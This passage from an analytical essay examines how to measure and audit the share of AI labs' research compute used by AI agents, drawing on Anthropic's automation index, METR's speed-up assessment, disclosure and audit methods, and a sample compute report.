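| Agents get cheaper and staff hand over far more work | 16 times | one eighth | 10% |
| Staff switch to a model four times as large | no change | 4 times | 20% |

The only lab whose share rises is the one where nobody delegated anything more.

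Delegation can grow fast enough to outweigh these effects. The median OpenAI researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Researchers are unlikely to have used that much more text to delegate the same work. A smaller change, such as a rise in the share from 10 to 15 percent over a few months, could easily come from a new model.

A lab could correct for much of this with a method from price statistics. Each month it would give the same hundred research tasks to whatever agents its staff were using and record how much compute the tasks took. If the agents' total compute quadrupled while the compute needed for the hundred tasks halved, the agents would be doing about eight times as much work. The correction would miss the value of tasks that only the newest agents can do.

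### Company growth and customer demand

Chan and colleagues propose comparing internal inference with customer serving. An advantage of this comparison is that better chips and serving software reduce the compute per token for both, so most of the change in efficiency cancels out if staff and customers use the same models.

The comparison's weakness is that customer demand can change quickly for reasons unrelated to research. The invented lab in the next table starts with 30,000 chips for customers and 7,000 for agents.

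| Event | Customer chips | Agent chips | Agent chips per 100 customer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30,000 | 7,000 | 23 |
| Demand doubles and the lab rents more chips | 60,000 | 7,000 | 12 |
| Demand doubles, but there are no chips to rent, so the lab takes half of the agents' chips | 33,500 | 3,500 | 10 |
| A rival takes a third of the customers | 20,000 | 7,000 | 35 |
| A rival takes a third of the customers and the lab gives the spare chips to agents | 20,000 | 17,000 | 85 |

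The ratio varies more than eightfold across the rows, although the agents are equally capable and the researchers equally willing to use them in each. During a shortage, the ratio falls when researchers may want agents the most. When demand drops, the agents may get chips only because the lab has no better use for them.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026 and $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If compute for customers grew in proportion, the company's agents had to double their compute to keep the ratio between the two constant. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of remarks by the company's finance chief, Anthropic can use the same chips to develop models, speed up its own work or serve customers. The ratio therefore depends partly on a commercial decision about how to divide the chips.

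Agent compute per researcher separates automation from company growth better than the share does. If a lab doubles its research staff and each person uses agents as much as before, this figure stays the same, regardless of how many customers the lab gains. A chip shortage can still distort it.

### Compute as part of research spending

Chan and colleagues' Metric 13 is the capital share of AI research spending. For a lab, that is mostly the fraction of its research budget that goes to compute rather than to people. The idea comes from economics, where a rising capital share can be a sign that machines are replacing workers. Chan and colleagues think companies could track this share fairly easily, and they suggest that governments collect it confidentially.

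This metric can move in the opposite direction to the agents' share. At $17,000 per chip per year, the invented lab's 70,000 research chips cost $1.19 billion a year. We assume the lab also has 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 million each.

| | Compute's part of research spending | Agents' share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 54% | 10% |
| The lab adds 30,000 chips for a pretraining run | 63% | 7% |
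| Agents replace half of the researchers, using 7,000 chips that ran experiments | 70% | 20% |

The agents' share of compute and compute's share of spending both rise when agents replace people. But compute's share of spending also rises when the lab buys chips for any other reason, such as a larger training run, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean more automation. The main strength of this measure is that it doesn't depend on how the lab divides its chips between agents and experiments, which is hard for outsiders to check.

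A narrower measure compares the cost of running agents with the cost of researchers, leaving out training and experiments. Rough estimates for OpenAI imply that agents cost about $550,000 a year per researcher in August and $1.7 million in October. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, agents' share of the combined cost rose from about 35 percent to 63 percent, while their estimated share of all compute rose only from 2 to 5 percent. These estimates are probably too high, but they show that agents can account for much of a lab's spending on research labour even when they use little of its compute.

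### Whether the work advances research

A lab's agents can do a lot of work without speeding up its research much. Some of their work fails, and some is work nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a tenth version of a chart. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents write a thousand small tools that staff would never have written, the agents' fraction of the work rises even if the tools make no difference to the next model.

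Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that the lab's progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

These findings are compatible. If researchers spend 40 percent of their time on code and AI halves that time, they get 1.25 times as much done. Under Greenblatt's formula, research then speeds up by only 13 percent, because compute for experiments stays the same. A change that small would be hard to see in a capability index.

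Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This gives a different impression from the October report. The effect may have grown since then, or he may have counted benefits that don't affect the index.

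### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measures automation more directly, by looking at how its staff do each kind of task. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. The levels in between rise from AI assistance through collaboration to work that AI leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

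To build the index, Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. IT之家 reports that this produced about 15,000 model development tasks, which Anthropic sorted into 542 categories of varying detail, with 378 in the most detailed group. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

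By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at the collaboration level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent may make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the level at which AI leads, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all past it. More than 64 percent of the work was still between collaboration and AI leadership in August, so the index could jump again.

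The grading has weaknesses too. A separate grader can catch some of the first model's mistakes, but both are versions of Claude and may overrate Claude in the same ways. They also work from written records, which leave out much of what people contribute. For example, if a researcher rejects three bad ideas on the way to work and gives an agent the fourth, she has made the main decision, but the record contains only her instruction and the agent's work.

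The source of the task list could bias the trend. By July, staff may have stopped doing some of February's tasks and started others that only agents made worthwhile. If Anthropic used the July list for both months, it measured how far AI had taken over July's tasks, and the rise may look larger than it was.

Even a perfect index could differ from the agents' share of compute. Agents also use inference in collaborative work, which the 26 percent does not include. A collaborative task that keeps many agents running for days can use far more compute than a task that AI leads. The index is still better evidence of automation than the compute share because it at least records who did what.

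### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Neither the compute share nor the index shows whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR studied that question at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

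The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

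Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump when the much larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from training a larger model needn't mean that research had become faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out there having been only a jump, though one could argue for that from public models alone.

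METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the speed-up itself, and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other factors had a larger role in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that one of these was reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress from the same research effort.

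Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI would have to speed up researchers by more than that, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, making progress 1.7 times as fast with no extra experiment compute requires 2.6 times as much labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a much higher figure for the gain in labour. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast if training compute grows as before. If labour and experiments are equally important, the required increase in labour is the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas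 get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about twelvefold, though such self-reports are unreliable.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a lab has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Some of the speedup then comes from the added compute.

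Greenblatt's formula shows how much more a lab should buy. The gain from one more unit of experiment compute is:

0.45 × (labour ÷ experiment compute)<sup>0.55</sup>

If AI doubles labour, this gain rises by about 46 percent. It then falls as the lab adds experiment compute, returning to its old level once that compute has also doubled. A lab that can buy chips at a constant price should therefore expand both by the same factor. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute, with the other 20 percent due to something else.

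The result depends on how far Anthropic actually expanded its experiment compute beyond the earlier trend. The table extends the calculation to smaller increases.

| Increase in experiment compute beyond trend when AI doubles labour | AI's part of the gain from AI and compute together | AI's part of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 1.24 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.41 times | 71% | 57% |
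| 1.66 times | 63% | 50% |
| 2 times | 55% | 44% |

One objection is that chips get more expensive as a lab buys more of them, so the lab would buy fewer than the formula suggests. Tadepalli replies that AI would keep 80 percent of the joint gain only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Rental prices rose by only about 30 percent in early 2026. But when chips are scarce, the real cost of using one for research includes the revenue it could have earned from customers, and that revenue may have risen much more than rental prices.

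Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. For AI's share of the joint gain to be 80 percent, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment, and Tadepalli doubts that a lab would get such an important decision so wrong for a year. Anthropic's finance chief reportedly spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute, which supports Tadepalli's view, but long delays in getting new chips are evidence against it.

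Third, labour may matter more than the formula assumes. With an exponent of 0.8 for labour, AI would still account for 80 percent of the joint gain even if Anthropic expanded compute fully. Tadepalli answers that labs spend more on research compute than on staff. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent on labour should be below 0.55, and AI's part of the gain would be even smaller.

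The most serious objection is that, according to Davidson, the growth of labour has accelerated but the growth of compute has not. Compute growing at its old rate helps sustain the old rate of progress, but it can't explain why progress has sped up.

Anthropic's spending gives this objection some support. Its compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025 and at an annual rate of about 3.6 times from 2025 to the first half of 2026, so growth did not accelerate. Monthly spending then more than doubled in the third quarter, partly because of expensive short-term chips. However, these figures cover all compute, and Anthropic could have moved chips from customers or training runs to experiments without spending more.

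### The breakdown that would help

The best evidence would be Anthropic's monthly chip-hours for experiments since early 2024, in H100-equivalents, with agents and the main training runs listed separately. If experiment compute used to grow fourfold a year and is still growing at that rate, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If AI and extra compute together made research 1.7 times as fast and Anthropic adjusted fully, experiment compute should have grown about 6.8-fold in the past year rather than fourfold.

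Agents' compute should be reported separately because agents may have taken most of the new research compute. If research compute grew much faster than before but compute for experiments kept growing at its earlier rate, the extra compute would have gone to running agents, and the extra progress would be due to their labour. With only a single total for research compute, this would look like evidence for Tadepalli's view.

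Anthropic probably has most of these records. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the company gave it data on training compute in each domain, along with metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

No breakdown can determine what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because agents had produced more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the extra chips. METR may have credited AI with both. Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of the 80 percent figure. His own figure of 44 percent is the better guide to what would happen if a government capped research compute but let labs keep their agents.

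### Reading a high, low, rising or falling share

When chips are scarce, a high share is good evidence that a lab values its agents' work, because every chip that runs an agent could have run an experiment instead. It is weak evidence when the agents use spare capacity, or when staff can use as much AI as they like without justifying it.

A low share doesn't rule out extensive automation. One percent of the invented lab's research compute is 700 chips. Those chips could do the work of 14 researchers if an agent needs 50 chips to match one researcher, or of 700 if it needs only one chip. To work out from a low share how much research AI could be doing, we also need to know how much compute the agents need for a given amount of work.

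If the share rises over several months, the most likely cause is that researchers are delegating more work to agents, provided that the agents' compute per researcher is also rising and the compute needed for a fixed set of tasks is not. Even then, the added work may not have sped up the research. If the share stays level, agents may still be taking over more of the work, because the best share of compute to give them can stop rising while they keep improving.

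A falling share is the hardest change to interpret. The share can fall because agents need less compute for the same work, a new training run starts, or the lab decides to use more compute for experiments, even if people have taken no work back from agents. To conclude that people have taken work back, one would also need evidence that agents are completing fewer tasks or leading less of the work.

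## Reporting the share and checking it

A lab can calculate its agents' share from its own records, but outsiders have to trust whoever did the calculation. They need to know the numerator and denominator, the dates the figure covers, and whether anyone independent checked it against the records. For Anthropic's 12 percent figure, the press accounts give only the dates. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's later assessment of the company did not verify how Anthropic allocated its compute.

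### Who tracks it and who sees it

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they distribute compute. They say governments should set up systems to receive the figures in confidence, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Third parties, such as non-profit research groups, should estimate the distribution from public sources.

They suggest that governments also collect figures on how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, because no single measure tracks automation perfectly. Those figures would include important decisions that barely affect the compute share because an agent can make them with very little inference.

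Industry totals keep each lab's figures private only if enough labs report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's, whereas with three, each can work out only the sum of the other two. Totals also hide differences between labs. If three labs have equal amounts of research compute and their agents use 5, 10 and 30 percent of it, the industry figure is 15 percent, which describes none of them well. A government that wanted to know which lab was automating fastest would need each lab's figures, though it could still publish only the industry figure.

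Third parties can estimate a lab's total compute much better than its agents' share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This agrees with its chip count of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which is 11 to 15 percent of the 12 to 16 million then running. Under the earlier estimate, the agents' share at OpenAI could be anywhere from 0.04 to 16 percent.

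### The case for secrecy

A competitor could learn a good deal from a full breakdown of a lab's compute. If the lab doubled the chips it used for reinforcement learning and cut back on pretraining, its rivals would learn which method it considered more promising without running the experiments behind that decision themselves. They would learn much less from the agents' share alone. A rival that knows agents use 10 percent of a lab's research compute still doesn't know what they work on or which of their experiments succeeded.

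METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good test of how much a lab can safely disclose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access to internal data and staff than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially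 sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers can't tell whether the company had chips to spare. They would need to know this to interpret a high share of compute going to agents.

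The interviews add some detail but no quantities. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Chip-hours for agents and for the runs they launched, along with the number of researchers, would show how widely the first researcher's account applied and help test the second's.

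Anthropic's reason for secrecy is convincing for estimates of algorithmic progress, because these could show a rival which methods work. It would be much weaker for the two agents' shares, especially if the lab published them after a three-month delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to publish some figures on their agents, so they evidently consider some disclosure safe.

Secrecy also can't fully justify skipping a check. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The 6 percent Anthropic reported for safety is therefore still the company's own estimate. METR could have checked it in private and published only whether it agreed.

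### How an accurate figure can mislead

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR read both versions and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed it. A lab could similarly describe its agents' 9.8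 percent share as "under 10 percent", so it should report the exact number and a margin of error.

A lab can mislead readers even with an exact number. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 70,000 of them for research. Over one quarter, the number of chips running its research agents rises from 7,000 to 14,000, so the agent inference share of research compute doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The table shows four ways the lab could report a smaller figure without making up any data.

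| What the lab does | Share it reports | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a week when a server upgrade cut the agents to 8,000 chips | 11% | Compare it with the weeks before and after |
| Divides by all compute instead of research compute | 14% | Reconcile the total with audited spending and with the chips available |
| Counts 5,000 chips of agents that test code as evaluation | 13% | Re-classify a random sample of the work |
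| Buys half of the agents' work from another company and uses the freed chips for experiments | 10% | Examine purchasing records |

A lab that used the last three methods together could report 4.5 percent, less than half its original share, even though its agents were doing twice as much work.

**The chosen week.** According to EconoTimes, Anthropic published its figures for one week of July about two months later, so it could have compared several weeks before choosing one. There is no evidence that it did. A lab can remove the doubt by announcing the dates in advance or by reporting every week. In the example, a 13-week average that included the upgrade would be about 19 percent. Outsiders can check that a lab's reports leave no gaps, but they would need its records to tell whether a single published week was typical.

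If a lab publishes the total it divides by in chip-hours, outsiders can compare that total with the company's accounts. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion. Over the quarter's 2,208 hours, that would pay for about 1 million H100-equivalents at $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, or about 2.3 million at $1.95. If Anthropic reported chip-hours equal to only 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would have to explain an average price of almost $9 an hour. The total might include only research compute or leave out part of the company's capacity.

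This comparison can reveal that a lab has left out half its chips, but it can't detect an omission of a tenth. An auditor who could read the rental contracts would know the prices and could detect much smaller omissions. The auditor should also compare a full year of usage with the annual accounts, because financial auditors examine those more thoroughly than quarterly accounts.

The number of chips a lab has limits its total chip-hours. In one week, 100,000 chips provide 16.8 million chip-hours, so the lab's categories, including idle time, should add up to that. If they add up to only 14 million, the lab has left out the equivalent of about 16,700 chips.

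Electricity gives a rougher check on the number of chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 1.9 gigawatts and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 110-megawatt site with a similar mix of chips would therefore hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can make this estimate if they have a reliable figure for the site's capacity. Readings of the power a site actually draws can help show whether supposedly idle chips are busy, but getting them usually requires the cooperation of the lab or its electricity supplier. Neither method can separate agents' use from customers' use, because the same request to the same model uses the same electricity whoever sends it.

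An auditor can check for relabelled work by drawing a random sample of the lab's work, classifying each item without seeing the lab's label, and comparing the results with the lab's labels. The sample should give every chip-hour an equal chance of selection, because a sample of jobs would consist mostly of small ones. It also has to include the servers that run agents, since their work may not appear as jobs in the scheduler.

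For a sample of n chip-hours, the standard error of a share p is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true share is 20 percent and the auditor samples 400 chip-hours, the standard error is 2 percentage points. The result will be between 16 and 24 percent about 95 times in 100, so the auditor would very probably notice that the lab's figure of 13 percent was wrong. Narrowing the range to between 19 and 21 percent would take a sample of about 6,400 chip-hours.

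Checking a sample of 400 items would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each. METR's team had roughly 1,100 working hours at Anthropic, so a similar team could do this check in less than a tenth of that time. The check requires the job records and the agents' logs, so nobody can do it from outside the lab.

If a lab sent some of its agents' work to another company's AI, its own chip records would show only that its agents had become less busy. Its bills would show payments to the other company, and the auditor could ask which teams had used the service. Outsiders would rarely find out, since a supplier's accounts seldom show what each customer bought. The lab should therefore report its spending on outside AI services for research.

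### Evaluators inside the labs

The most useful checks require internal records, so independent evaluators need access to those records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including how the company allocates compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani.

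Dario Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has close social ties to the staff of AI companies and shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also argues that it has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

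METR's assessment gives some support to both sides. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free tokens for the work, and it published conclusions the company might not have welcomed. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its evidence. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed the work.

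Gyges's point about authority is the most important one for compute. If evaluators can't insist on finishing a check, a lab can drop any check whose result might be embarrassing. Embedded evaluators should therefore have a written list of checks that the lab can't cancel, and the right to publish whether the figures passed. Evaluators may find it easier to be independent when checking compute than in most of METR's work, because reconciling chip-hours with bills is close to ordinary auditing. An accounting firm with no ties to AI researchers could do it, with technical help to classify the sample.

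Continuous access would also make it harder for a lab to choose a favourable week. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave it a good view of one period, but an evaluator who stayed all year could notice when a definition changed or a large block of work moved to another supplier.

### Rules that would depend on the figures

A policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would require much of this accounting. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The proposal, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), calls "pacing" vague and offers a conditional version.

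The first step is to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that passed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff out of those activities. It could use those resources to serve customers, develop new applications, or do research that makes automation safer or society more resilient. Fist and colleagues note that under such a system, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

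Suppose a lab agreed to move 10,000 chips from its research agents to serving customers. To check compliance, an inspector would need the lab's compute by activity before and after the move. After allowing for any new chips, the number running research agents should fall by 10,000 and the number serving customers should rise by the same amount. But little would have changed if one of those customers was a subsidiary doing AI research for the lab. A lab would have more reason to relabel its research this way once compliance depended on the labels.

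The agents' share would be a poor threshold on its own. Suppose the limit is 12 percent of research compute, and a lab's agents use 10,000 of its 70,000 research chips, or 14 percent. The lab could get below the limit by adding 20,000 chips for a pretraining run, which would reduce the share to 11 percent. It would then be doing more AI research than before, with just as much automation. A limit on the agents' chip-hours would avoid this problem, though regulators would have to revise it as agents became more efficient.

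Fist and colleagues also recommend ways to make the figures easier to check. They want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help lead a consortium with industry that develops verification technology and coordinates the construction of a fully verifiable data center. They also want the government to track sales of US chips, which would help outsiders check a lab's total.

As of December 2026, no US federal law seems to require a breakdown of a lab's compute. In August, Fist and colleagues were still recommending that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Chan and Huamani reported in November that the administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In the European Union, Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used to train each one, but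 this doesn't show how a lab divides its chips among agents, experiments and customers.

Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators monitor its compute comes closer, but it is voluntary and covers only one company. There is probably no requirement, though state laws or voluntary agreements with governments could contain one.

### A specimen report

The report below is for the hypothetical lab whose 100,000 chips were sorted into ten categories earlier. It assumes the lab used them the same way for 13 weeks. The lab's 1,000 researchers, its spending and its earlier figures are also invented. The public would see the shares and the audit result, while the government would receive the amounts in confidence.

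| Line | Example entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | All 13 weeks to September 27, 2026 | Public |
| Unit | H100-equivalent hours reserved | Public |
| Agent inference share of research compute | 10% (previous quarter: 8%) | Public |
| Agent-directed share of research compute | 25% (previous quarter: 21%) | Public |
| Agent-directed share, counting only runs that agents designed | 14% (previous quarter: 11%) | Public |
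| Compute agents need for a fixed set of 100 tasks | 5 chip-hours (previous quarter: 8) | Public |
| Changes in definitions, with earlier figures recalculated | None | Public |
| Auditor's sample | 400 chip-hours, of which 388 had the right label | Public |
| Total compute available | 218.4 million chip-hours | Government |
| External serving | 61.2 million | Government |
| Research compute | 131.0 million | Government |
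| Research agents, within research compute | 13.1 million | Government |
| Agent-launched runs, within research compute | 19.7 million | Government |
| Runs with no label for who launched them | 0.9 million | Government |
| Reinforcement learning attempts, including any in agent-launched runs | 26.2 million | Government |
| AI systems that monitor research agents | 2.2 million | Government |
| Internal agents outside AI research | 4.4 million | Government |
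| Idle | 21.8 million | Government |
| Research staff | 1,000 | Government |
| Compute spending, reconciled with the accounts | $546 million | Government |
| Spending on other companies' AI services for research | $20 million | Government |
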